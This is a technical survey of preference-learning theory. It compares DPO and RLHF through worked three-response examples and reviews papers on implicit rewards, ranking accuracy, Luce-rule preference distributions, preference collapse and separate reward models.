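In the example with β = 1, DPO selects the reward (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97). The more usual convention for reward models sets the average reward to zero, which would give (−0.7, 0.3, 1.3) when averaging over the reference policy's responses. DPO's choice also changes with β. At β = 0.5 it is (−1.31, −0.31, 0.69), although the annotators and their choices are the same. The sign of an implicit reward therefore indicates little about quality. B's reward of −0.03 means that its probability fell slightly in training, from 0.3 to 0.292, because C's probability rose so much.

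Rafailov and colleagues use the same normalisation to explain why PPO can be unstable. This kind of training raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). At the optimal policy in the example, this quantity is 1.027 for all three responses. Every sample therefore adds a nonzero term to the gradient estimate, and the terms cancel only on average, which makes the estimate noisy. Subtracting β log Z(x) would make each term zero. The implicit reward needs no such correction, but in PPO developers approximate it with a learned value function, which can itself be hard to train, or with the reward of a single human-written response.

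### What the theorem covers

In the theorem, "some policy π" can be any assignment of positive probabilities to the responses for each prompt. Like the closed form, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a network that cannot express the optimal policy. It also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the policy, or that the records include the comparisons needed to identify it.

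The case for this view is strong within those limits. The reward model and the policy are fitted to the same records with the same loss, and the candidate reward functions differ only by constants that affect neither the choices nor the optimal policy. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover every pair, and the search is unrestricted, then RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, so it would be odd to say that only one of them had learned a reward.

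### The 2023 experiments

The original experiments tested whether DPO gets close to the common optimum in practice, which the theorem does not establish. They used models with up to 6 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

The most controlled experiment used film reviews. A GPT-2-large model continued the first few words of a review, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. They then ran DPO, PPO and simpler methods with different settings, for a total of 22 runs, and measured the true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't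 account for the whole difference. Since PPO and DPO should have the same optimum, the natural explanation is that PPO stopped further away from it. The experiment doesn't match the theory exactly, because the classifier always labelled the more positive review as the winner, whereas a Bradley-Terry annotator sometimes picks the other one.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent of the time, each at a sampling temperature of zero (always taking the most probable next token). PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's at higher temperatures. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54 per cent of the time when the prompt also asked which summary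 was more concise, and 47 per cent of the time when it didn't. DPO's four-point lead in the first comparison is smaller than this seven-point change from rewording the prompt.

When the same policies summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO's win rate against the human-written summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. At a temperature of 0.25, the win rates were 0.31 and 0.23. Rafailov and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that DPO policies can generalise about as well as PPO policies, and leave a fuller comparison with explicit reward models to later work.

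The third task was single-turn dialogue, with a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. No suitable reference model was available, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The researchers used this sampling method as a stand-in for PPO because they found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base model. The dialogue experiment therefore provides little evidence about how DPO compares with a well-run PPO.

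### The implicit reward and the policy's own probability

It is easy to read "the policy is a reward model" as a claim that the policy finds better responses more probable. The theorem makes no such claim. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to π_ref, and a response can gain a great deal and still be less probable than a worse one. Raising β to 3 in the example, which makes departures from the reference policy more costly, produces this result:

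| Response | Annotator's reward | π_ref | π* at β = 3 | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.382 | −0.806 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.194 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.298 | 1.194 |

The implicit rewards differ by exactly 1 and 2, so they predict the annotator's choices perfectly. The policy still produces A most often and C least often. This policy is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, so an RLHF policy trained to convergence at β = 3 would do the same.

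Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often real models rank the preferred response y_w above the rejected response y_l. Their ranking accuracy is the share of records in which π(y_w|x) is at least as high as π(y_l|x). Reward accuracy, the more common measure, makes the same comparison using implicit rewards for a DPO model, or the reward model's scores in RLHF. In the table above, for pairs labelled by the higher reward, reward accuracy is 100 per cent and ranking accuracy is zero. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant because developers sample from π, not from the ratio π/π_ref. They don't propose it as a measure of a model's quality.

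Most of the preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60 per cent on common datasets. They also calculated the accuracy that each model would have if training had reached the optimum. If a proportion α of annotators prefers y_w, the closed form gives

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

A pair counts as correct when this ratio exceeds 1. On the AlpacaFarm validation set the results were as follows, with the median over a range of values of β as the ideal:

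| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The accuracies of 40 to 42 per cent reflect the length of the responses, not a preference for bad answers. Winning responses tend to be longer, and each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1. Normalising for length brings accuracy just above 50 per cent, but as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities.

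The ideal figures may be too high. When all annotators of a pair agreed, α was 1 and the formula would require an infinite ratio, so the researchers replaced 1 with a slightly smaller number, which still implies a very large reward gap. But a handful of annotators can easily agree on a pair that would split a larger group, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating one annotator's verdict as a certain preference. This could explain some of the shortfall of 19 to 59 percentage points.

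In training experiments that don't depend on the ideal figures, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked individual records. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

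Chen and colleagues explain this with a short theorem. Let c = log(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), which is positive if the reference policy ranks the pair incorrectly. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that record is at most −log σ(βc). In the example, c for a record in which C beat A is log 2.5, or 0.916, and the loss on such a record falls from 0.693 to 0.127 at the optimum. At β = 1 the threshold is 0.336, so the policy comes to rank the pair correctly before training reaches the optimum. At β = 3 the threshold is 0.062, below the loss at the optimum, so the ranking stays wrong.

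The paper calls this a flaw in the objective, but a more modest interpretation seems better supported. The objective requires correct rankings only where the annotators' preference is strong enough to outweigh the reference policy, and the experiments show that training stops far from the optimum. The theorem of Rafailov and colleagues equates two optima, so it can't by itself establish what a DPO model saved at its lowest validation loss has learned.

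Higher ranking accuracy would not necessarily help either. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses) rose together at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers saw the same pattern when they varied how much the reference policy counted in the loss. All of these runs used a single dataset.

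### Must the optimal policy prefer the winner?

A more recent paper turns the gap between reward and ranking into an objection to the equivalence itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every winning response a higher probability than the losing one. By the closed form, this requires

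log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

They argue that when a pair fails the condition, RLHF still optimizes its stated trade-off, while DPO optimizes an advantage over the reference policy and reaches a different solution.

A case with two responses is enough to test this. Let π_ref(y_w) = 0.1, so that π_ref(y_l) = 0.9, and let the reward gap be 1 and β be 1. The left side of the condition is log(1/9), or −2.197, and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. RLHF gives

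π*(y_w) = 0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.232.

For DPO, suppose there are unlimited labels from an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model. The annotator picks y_w in 73.1 per cent of comparisons and y_l in the other 26.9 per cent. If m is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the average loss is

−0.731 log σ(m) − 0.269 log σ(−m).

This is smallest when σ(m) = 0.731, or m = 1. The log odds of y_w under the trained policy are then −2.197 + 1 = −1.197, and π(y_w) is again 0.232. The two methods agree even though the condition fails, so the "only if" half of the claim is false for data of this kind. For DPO to make y_w as probable as y_l, m would have to be 2.197, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.9 that the annotator picks y_w. The average loss would then be 0.696, slightly worse than the untrained policy's 0.693.

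The error is in the appendix proof of that half. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF-optimal policy, raise the odds of the winner on a pair that fails the condition, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the records in which that response won. If they also counted the records in which it lost, the loss would rise. In the example, moving m from 1 to 2 increases the average loss from 0.582 to 0.665. They also never use the fact that the pair fails the condition, so the same step would also work for a pair that satisfies it. That would contradict the other half of the theorem, in which the RLHF-optimal policy minimises the DPO loss.

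One-sided data do cause a problem. Many datasets label each pair only once, and the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as m grows, whether or not the reference policy ranks the pair correctly. The loss of a separate reward model also keeps falling as the gap between its scores grows. In both cases something else has to stop the growth, such as early stopping or the limits of the network. These may act differently on a reward model and on a policy, which is a good reason, unrelated to the sign of the optimal policy's preference, to expect different results from the two methods in practice.

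Yang and colleagues concede much of this in their appendices. They acknowledge that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whatever the optimal policy prefers, and that RLHF also favours the losing response when the condition fails. They maintain that in RLHF this is an explicit trade-off that a developer can adjust through β, whereas DPO's loss curve doesn't reveal it. Their practical warning is sound, since neither a falling DPO loss nor a rising reward in RLHF shows that the policy now gives winning responses a higher probability than losing ones.

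The paper is more useful as a study of ranking and optimisation. The condition correctly identifies the pairs that the optimal policy will rank in the wrong order, and Yang and colleagues estimate that these made up 45.5 per cent of their dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. The log odds between the two responses under π_ref had a standard deviation of about 47, while the correction from the reward, which is the reward gap divided by β, averaged 0.20. That average implies a reward gap of 0.02, at which a Bradley-Terry annotator would choose almost at random, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. However, even a gap of 1 would give a correction of only 10, which is small next to a standard deviation of 47.

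These magnitudes show why wrong rankings persist. If a pair's log odds under π_ref are −47 and β = 0.1, the policy has to reach m = 4.7 before the winner becomes the more probable response. By then, the record's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009. The gradient on a record the winner won never vanishes in this region, so it is more accurate to say that the policy progresses slowly than that it is trapped, as Yang and colleagues describe it. Where annotators are divided, the policy ought to stop before the ranking changes.

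Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin from m inside the loss so that training keeps increasing m for longer. The margin is a constant γ times 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x). These reciprocals are extremely large for responses of ordinary length, and they recommend in an appendix a fixed margin as the most practical form. In the main experiment, CPO won 32.6 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, while DPO won 28.9 per cent.

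The difference was larger when the researchers deliberately spoiled the reference policy. They fine-tuned it on the losing responses from part of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs with their correct labels. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions, and are adjusted for length:

| Share of data used to spoil π_ref | Pairs failing the condition | DPO | CPO |
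|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

This is good evidence that DPO suffers from a bad reference policy and that a margin helps, but it is not evidence that DPO departs from RLHF. The comparison includes no policy trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and the closed form implies that a bad reference policy would hold such a policy back too. The sign condition also may not explain CPO's advantage. Yang and colleagues tried a version of DPO that removes the supposed fault directly by replacing every negative log odds under π_ref with zero. With the original reference policy, this version's length-adjusted win rate was 23.9 per cent, against 34.0 per cent for CPO.

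## The view that preference fitting imitates a distribution

Training against a reward under a KL penalty is equivalent to matching a distribution, the Boltzmann policy π*, so some researchers describe preference training as imitation. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) sorts such methods by how the developer constructs a target distribution that expresses the preferences and how they then approximate it with a model that can generate text. The choice of target is contentious. The policy might copy a distribution that governs the annotator's choices or the distribution of responses the annotator chose. These distributions are different, and in general neither is π*.

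### The annotator's implicit preference distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start from a hypothesis about human choice that psychologists call the Luce choice rule. A person has an implicit preference distribution p* over outcomes, and prefers y to y' with probability

p*(y)/(p*(y) + p*(y')).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log p* as the reward. (The formulas omit x because everything here holds for each prompt separately.) In the three-response example, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives p* = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), so the probability of picking C over B is 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245), or 0.731, as before.

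Their first theorem concerns an ordinary reward model. Suppose the annotator follows the Luce rule and every pair of responses has a positive chance of appearing in the dataset. Then the reward-model loss is smallest when exp(r(y)) is proportional to p*(y), so the fitted reward is log p* plus a constant. This follows because the loss reaches its minimum only if the model's choice probabilities match the annotator's on every pair, and, as with equivalent rewards, these probabilities fix the reward up to a constant.

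Within this class of equivalent rewards, Rafailov and colleagues choose the one for which Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = 1, while Dumoulin and colleagues choose the one for which Σ exp(r(y)) = 1. In the example, the second reward is (−2.408, −1.408, −0.408), the logarithm of p*. The DPO paper's subtitle describes a language model as secretly a reward model, and Dumoulin and colleagues reply that a reward model secretly learns the annotator's implicit preference distribution.

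They checked the theorem with a simulated annotator who compared numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's p* had two peaks, a narrow one at −2.5 and a wider one at 2.5. They trained a small neural network reward on 32,768 comparisons of random pairs, and the exponential of the learned reward, after rescaling, closely matched both peaks.

If the fitted reward is log p*, a developer can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly, using log π(y) as the score. A policy's probabilities add to one, so the best fit is π = p*, and no reference policy is needed. What DPO imitates is less obvious, because it uses a reference policy.

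### What DPO imitates depends on the annotator

Dumoulin and colleagues extend the Luce rule to a family of choice equations:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(Ω_p(y) − Ω_p(y')), where Ω_p(y) = f(y) log p(y) + g(y) and f(y) > 0.

The Luce rule has f = 1 and g = 0. Their second theorem states that if the annotator chooses by such an equation with p = p*, and the developer fits a policy using the same f and g with p = π, then the best fit is π = p*. As before, the two scores can differ only by a constant K, so f(y) log p*(y) = f(y) log π(y) + K, or p*(y) = π(y) exp(K/f(y)). Since p* and π both sum to one, the average of exp(K/f(y)) over responses from π must be 1. A positive K would make the average greater than 1 and a negative K would make it less than 1, so K is zero.

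DPO's score is β log π(y) − β log π_ref(y), so it belongs to the family with f = β and g = −β log π_ref. If annotators choose by this equation, DPO recovers their p*. These annotators would reward a response for how much it improves on what the reference model usually writes.

If they follow the Luce rule instead, the best fit satisfies log p*(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + K, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β).

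This is the Boltzmann policy, since log p* is the reward up to a constant. It is a product of the reference policy and a sharpened or flattened version of p*. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations with β set to 1, 4 and 16.

Comparisons alone cannot show which kind of annotator a developer has. In the example with β = 1, both kinds pick each response over each other response with the same probabilities, so DPO ends at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) in both cases. This distribution is p* for annotators who judge relative to π_ref, but p* for Luce annotators is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665).

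The Luce rule seems a more natural description of how people choose. Annotators who judge relative to π_ref, with p* fixed, would have to choose differently if the developer changed the reference model or β, and they usually know neither. They might still discount ordinary fluency, which most reference models share. But under the simpler Luce rule, DPO does not imitate p*, and in the example no value of β would make it do so.

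A different choice equation gives the developer more control. With f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) log π_ref for the policy, and a Luce annotator, the best fit is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) p*(y)^α.

At α = 0.5 the example gives (0.250, 0.320, 0.430), halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. At α = 1 it gives p*.

### Four distributions in the example

The candidates so far, and the distribution of preferred responses, are all easy to compute for A, B and C.

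| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π_ref | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Preferred responses, both members of each pair from π_ref | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.304 |
| Implicit preference distribution p* (Luce rule) | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| DPO optimum at β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |

For the preferred responses, suppose that the developer draws both members of each pair independently from π_ref. The probability that the winner is y is

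2 π_ref(y) Σ_y' π_ref(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')).

The factor 2 is there because y can be either member of the pair, and the term with y' = y has σ(0) = 0.5. The three values are

- A: 2 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.119) = 0.355
- B: 2 × 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.269) = 0.342
- C: 2 × 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.304

The DPO optimum is the product of π_ref and p*, rescaled. The products are 0.045, 0.073 and 0.133, which add up to 0.251.

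A repeated contest shows how the rows are related. The developer draws a response from π_ref to be the holder. In each round, the developer draws a challenger from π_ref, and the annotator decides which of the two stays as holder. After one round, the holder's distribution is that of the preferred responses. After two rounds it is (0.278, 0.348, 0.374), and after many rounds it settles at the DPO optimum for β = 1. If the challenger is instead A, B or C with equal probability, the holder's distribution settles at p*. Dumoulin and colleagues cite a contest of this kind run by the psychologists Sanborn and Griffiths, who drew samples from human subjects' p* by letting the subjects decide which samples to accept.

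So p* can be the long-run result of the annotator's choices when every response is equally likely to be the challenger, and it need not be anything the annotator has in mind. The preferred responses in a dataset have won only one comparison each.

### Imitating the chosen responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF imitates the distribution of chosen responses. They define a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)) and fit it to the winning responses by maximum likelihood, treating them as demonstrations. The loss for one record is

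−r(x,y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)).

To avoid computing this sum, the partition function, they replace its π_ref with a distribution that puts probability one half on each of y_w and y_l. Up to a constant, the result is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), the usual reward-model loss. The reinforcement learning stage then trains a policy to match the fitted policy. They conclude that RLHF with β = 1 is at equilibrium when the policy equals the distribution of chosen responses.

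The replacement changes the answer when both responses come from π_ref. Without it, maximum likelihood would give the reward log(0.355/0.5), log(0.342/0.3) and log(0.304/0.2), or (−0.344, 0.130, 0.418). The gap between C and A would be 0.762, which implies that the annotator picks C over A 68 per cent of the time, while the true figure is 88 per cent. Minimizing the reward-model loss on the same data gives the correct gap of 2, and the policy built from that reward is the DPO optimum.

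Even if the annotator always picked C when it appeared, C would make up only 36 per cent of the winners, because only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of pairs contain it. The DPO optimum gives C a probability of 0.529. For β = 1 and pairs drawn from π_ref, the distribution of winners matches the DPO optimum only if the annotator is indifferent between all the responses.

The claim does hold for a different kind of dataset. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss by assuming that the preferred response is sampled from the target distribution and the rejected one from a separate proposal distribution. This is noise contrastive estimation with one noise sample. If the proposal distribution is π_ref and β = 1, the best-fitting policy is the distribution of the preferred responses. For example, if the preferred answers were written by experts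 and the rejected ones were sampled from the reference model, DPO with β = 1 would imitate the experts.

All of these conditions matter. With β = 0.1, the fitted policy would raise the ratio between the experts' distribution and π_ref to the tenth power, exaggerating every difference between them. If the rejected responses came from some other model, the policy would correct for that model's tendencies instead of the reference policy's.

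Xiao, Yuan and colleagues ask why supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses works worse than RLHF if both have the same optimum. They note that reaching the optimum would require full data coverage and unlimited computation. They also point to the direction of the KL divergence, since fine-tuning penalises the policy for missing any part of the target, while RLHF lets it concentrate on high-reward regions. For pairs sampled from π_ref, a simpler explanation is that the two methods have different targets. Even with unlimited data and computation, fine-tuning on the chosen responses would yield a policy that answers A most often, with an expected reward of 0.949, while RLHF at β = 1 would reach 1.350.

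Their own method, direct imitation learning, contrasts the chosen responses with the rejected ones rather than with samples from π_ref. With the logistic version of its loss, the best fit in the example is about (0.25, 0.33, 0.42). This gives C a higher probability than it has among the chosen responses, so the method does not imitate them exactly either.

Other researchers define the target as the distribution of preferred responses. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) calls this distribution "true human preference", with the caveat that it depends on the annotator. The distribution also depends on where the candidate responses came from. It is a sensible target if experts wrote the preferred responses, but if they are the winners among pairs from π_ref, the "true human preference" in the example gives A, the worst response,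 the highest probability.

### Noisy choices and varied answers

In the example, a policy that copies p* exactly answers B about a quarter of the time. But an annotator who picks C over B 73 per cent of the time may not want B that often. They may have misread some answers or found the two hard to compare, and may be happiest with a policy that always answers C. The Luce rule is a hypothesis about choices between two responses. Treating p* as the ideal output requires a further assumption, and Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that p* is not obviously a good policy.

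Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, defend that assumption for some prompts. If 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent the other, a policy that maximises the reward with no penalty gives the majority's answer every time. They argue that this loses information people need. For example, a restaurant chain's decision on whether to add a vegan dish may depend on whether customers favour the dish by 90 to 10 or oppose it by 80 to 20. They call a policy "preference matching" if π(y|x) is proportional to exp(r(x,y)), which makes it equal to p*. In practice they ask for this only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion.

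This answers the objection when choices vary because people disagree, but not when they vary because people make mistakes. A split between people is also not quite the same as one annotator with a single p*.

They also work out which penalty leads to a preference-matching policy. Suppose that the developer maximises Σ_i π_i (r_i + R(π_i)) over probabilities π_i that add to one, where R is an unknown function. At the optimum, for some constant λ,

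r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R'(π_i) + λ = 0.

A preference-matching policy has r_i = log π_i plus a constant, so R(π) + π R'(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of π R(π), so integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its answers are. The right objective for preference matching is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy.

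The KL penalty satisfies this condition only if β = 1 and π_ref gives every response the same probability. In the earlier example of a 51 to 49 split, if β = 1 and the reference policy favours the majority's answer by 99 to 1, the optimal policy gives the minority's answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this preference collapse. If π_ref gives both answers the same probability but β = 0.1, the split becomes 60 to 40. Both distortions occur even if the reward model is accurate.

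*Beyond RLHF* (2025) deals with the objection more directly, by adding an exponent to the Luce rule. It assumes an ideal language model, here called p_ideal, and a positive number γ such that the annotator prefers y to y' with probability

p_ideal(y)^γ / (p_ideal(y)^γ + p_ideal(y')^γ).

The reward is then γ log p_ideal. A small γ represents an annotator who chooses noisily even though the ideal model rarely gives the worse answer. These three ideal models predict the same choices in the example:

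| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

So an annotator who picks C over B 73 per cent of the time may want B in a quarter of answers or in fewer than one in a hundred. The exponent γ separates the noise from the desired variety, but it can't be estimated from comparisons alone, because they determine only the product γ log p_ideal. The paper treats γ as a setting the developer chooses, usually between 0 and 1. To estimate it, a developer would need other evidence, such as a collection of answers in the proportions the annotator would like to see.

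*Beyond RLHF* also raises a problem for the usual RLHF objective. A developer would normally reduce a penalty that guards against errors as the number of comparisons grows. But if the penalty's weight β goes to zero, the policy collapses to a single response, and if β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to π_ref. Neither leads to the ideal model. The argument is strong if the penalty only guards against errors. On the Bayesian reading, or if π_ref contains information about good text that the annotators never supplied, β is part of what defines the target, so there is no reason to reduce it.

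The paper's remedy adds an entropy term with weight γ to the RLHF objective. Writing R for the learned reward, the optimal policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) exp(R(y)/(β+γ)).

If R = γ log p_ideal, this equals π_ref^(1−α) p_ideal^α with α = γ/(β + γ). Dumoulin and colleagues reached the same blend by changing the choice equation. With β = γ = 1, the example gives (0.250, 0.320, 0.430) again. When β goes to zero, the policy now approaches the ideal model instead of collapsing.

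For β = 0, the paper proves that the divergence between the ideal model and the fitted one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The result assumes that γ is known, that the ideal model is in a finite policy class, that rewards are bounded, and that the compared responses cover the relevant ones.

In its experiments, the new objectives did slightly better than their usual counterparts. On Reddit summaries with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, RLHF with the entropy term beat human-written summaries 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent for ordinary RLHF. A DPO-like method that scores responses by γ log π and adds a KL penalty won 59.0 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for DPO. These results measure quality, so they provide some support for the objectives as training methods but don't show that the policies' answers vary as annotators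 would want.

### Paraphrases, nonsense and length

The influence of π_ref, which Xiao, Li and colleagues call a bias, can also usefully keep an answer from gaining probability just because it can be phrased in many ways. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to phrase answer B, each with a reward of 1. A preference-matching policy treats each wording as a separate response, so their exponentials add up to 27.18, against 7.39 for C and 1 for A. The policy now gives some version of B 76 per cent of the time, although nobody's opinion of B has changed. Under the DPO optimum, the combined probability of the ten wordings stays at 0.292 if they share the reference probability of 0.3.

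Meaningless strings are a more serious case because there are so many of them. If we add a million nonsense strings to the example, each with a reward of −5, each one has a weight of only 0.0067, but together they account for 99.8 per cent of p*. A reference policy that almost never produces nonsense removes them from the DPO optimum.

Xiao, Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained the language model OPT-1.3B with the entropy term alone. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens over which it spread its probability at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF, and its text did not read naturally. They suspected that the reward model was unreliable on meaningless text. To fix this, they used the entropy term only where the reference probability was above a threshold and the KL penalty elsewhere.

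To test it, they compared the policy's relative probabilities for two responses with the reward model's choice probabilities. The average KL divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still far from a match, since a policy that put all its weight on one of two responses that the reward model scored equally would have a divergence of only 0.69.

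Length creates a similar problem for the Luce rule, because a particular long sentence is usually far less probable than a particular short one. For example, p* might produce long sentences 99.9 per cent of the time, spread evenly over 10^30 possibilities, and short ones the rest of the time, spread evenly over 10^10. Each short sentence then has a probability of 10^−13 and each long one about 10^−30. An annotator who follows the Luce rule with this p* would almost always pick a short sentence over a long one, even though samples from p* are nearly all long.

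Dumoulin and colleagues measured this with three language models trained on news sentences: one on sentences of under 50 tokens, one on sentences of up to 20, and one on sentences of 30 to 50. Each model served as the p* of a simulated annotator. The table gives the average probability that the annotator prefers a sentence of at most 20 tokens to one of at least 30.

| Training sentences for p* | Luce rule | Length-normalised rule |
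|---|---|---|
| Under 50 tokens | 0.993 | 0.362 |
| Up to 20 tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 to 50 tokens | 0.973 | 0.053 |

Even the annotator whose p* came from long sentences picks the short one 97 per cent of the time under the Luce rule. The length-normalised rule replaces p*(y) with p*(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens, and the same annotator then picks the short sentence 5 per cent of the time. This rule belongs to the family of choice equations, with f(y) = 1/|y| and g = 0, so the second theorem still applies. A developer who fits a policy with the same rule can recover p* and sample from it as usual.

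Real annotators tend to prefer slightly longer responses, so the plain Luce rule with a language model as p* describes them poorly. The same mismatch can make a trained policy's outputs longer. If annotators are indifferent to length and the policy's score is log π(y), the policy should give equally good sentences equal probability, and there are far more long sentences than short ones. This may be why the Llama-2-7B outputs in the preference-matching experiments averaged 254 tokens in the version with the 1.57 divergence, compared with 108 under ordinary RLHF. DPO's score has less of this problem because dividing by π_ref removes much of the length effect that both policies share.

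Even with the right choice equation, a dataset of realistic size is too small to recover p*. Dumoulin and colleagues used 32,768 comparisons in their language experiments, while a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^224 sequences of 50 tokens. They find it puzzling that preference training works as well as it does, and they offer two possible explanations. A pretrained model may already concentrate on the small region of plausible text, so fewer comparisons are enough, or the comparisons may move the model in a good direction without capturing p* in full.

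## The view that the reward should be learned separately

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industry and open-source results in which fitting a reward model and then training a policy with it did better than fitting the policy directly to the annotators' comparisons. The reward model seems unnecessary if a policy can supply its own scores, and the paper puts this objection in terms of information. A developer computes the reward model from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about the annotators than the comparisons do. New responses from the policy add none either, because the same reward model labels them.

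Two familiar explanations for why learning the reward separately helps fit language models badly. The first comes from robotics, where a learner that acts in its environment experiences the consequences of its mistakes and can learn to recover from them, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. The second is that rewards come from a smaller class of functions than policies do, but developers usually build the reward model from a network at least as large as the policy.

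### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. In the simpler case without a reference policy, a policy scores each response by log π(y|x). If the reward-model class contains exactly the scoring functions that the policy class can produce, then fitting a reward model and fitting a policy minimize the same loss over the same functions, so both find the same best function, log π̂. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy. That policy is proportional to exp(log π̂), so it is π̂.

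In the three-response example, both methods recover the implicit preference distribution p* if optimisation is exact. This holds for any set of comparisons, even a small or badly chosen one.

With a reference policy and β = 1, RLHF ends at a policy proportional to π_ref π̂. A limited network might be able to express π̂ but not this product. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy class contains the best unrestricted fit under each loss, with and without the reference policy. Under that assumption, RLHF and DPO agree again.

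### A controlled comparison

To find out where the theory fails, they tested both routes under conditions as similar as they could make them. The task was to summarise Reddit posts with models from the Pythia family. They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then used about 93,000 human comparisons to train two copies of it, one as a policy with DPO and the other as a reward model.

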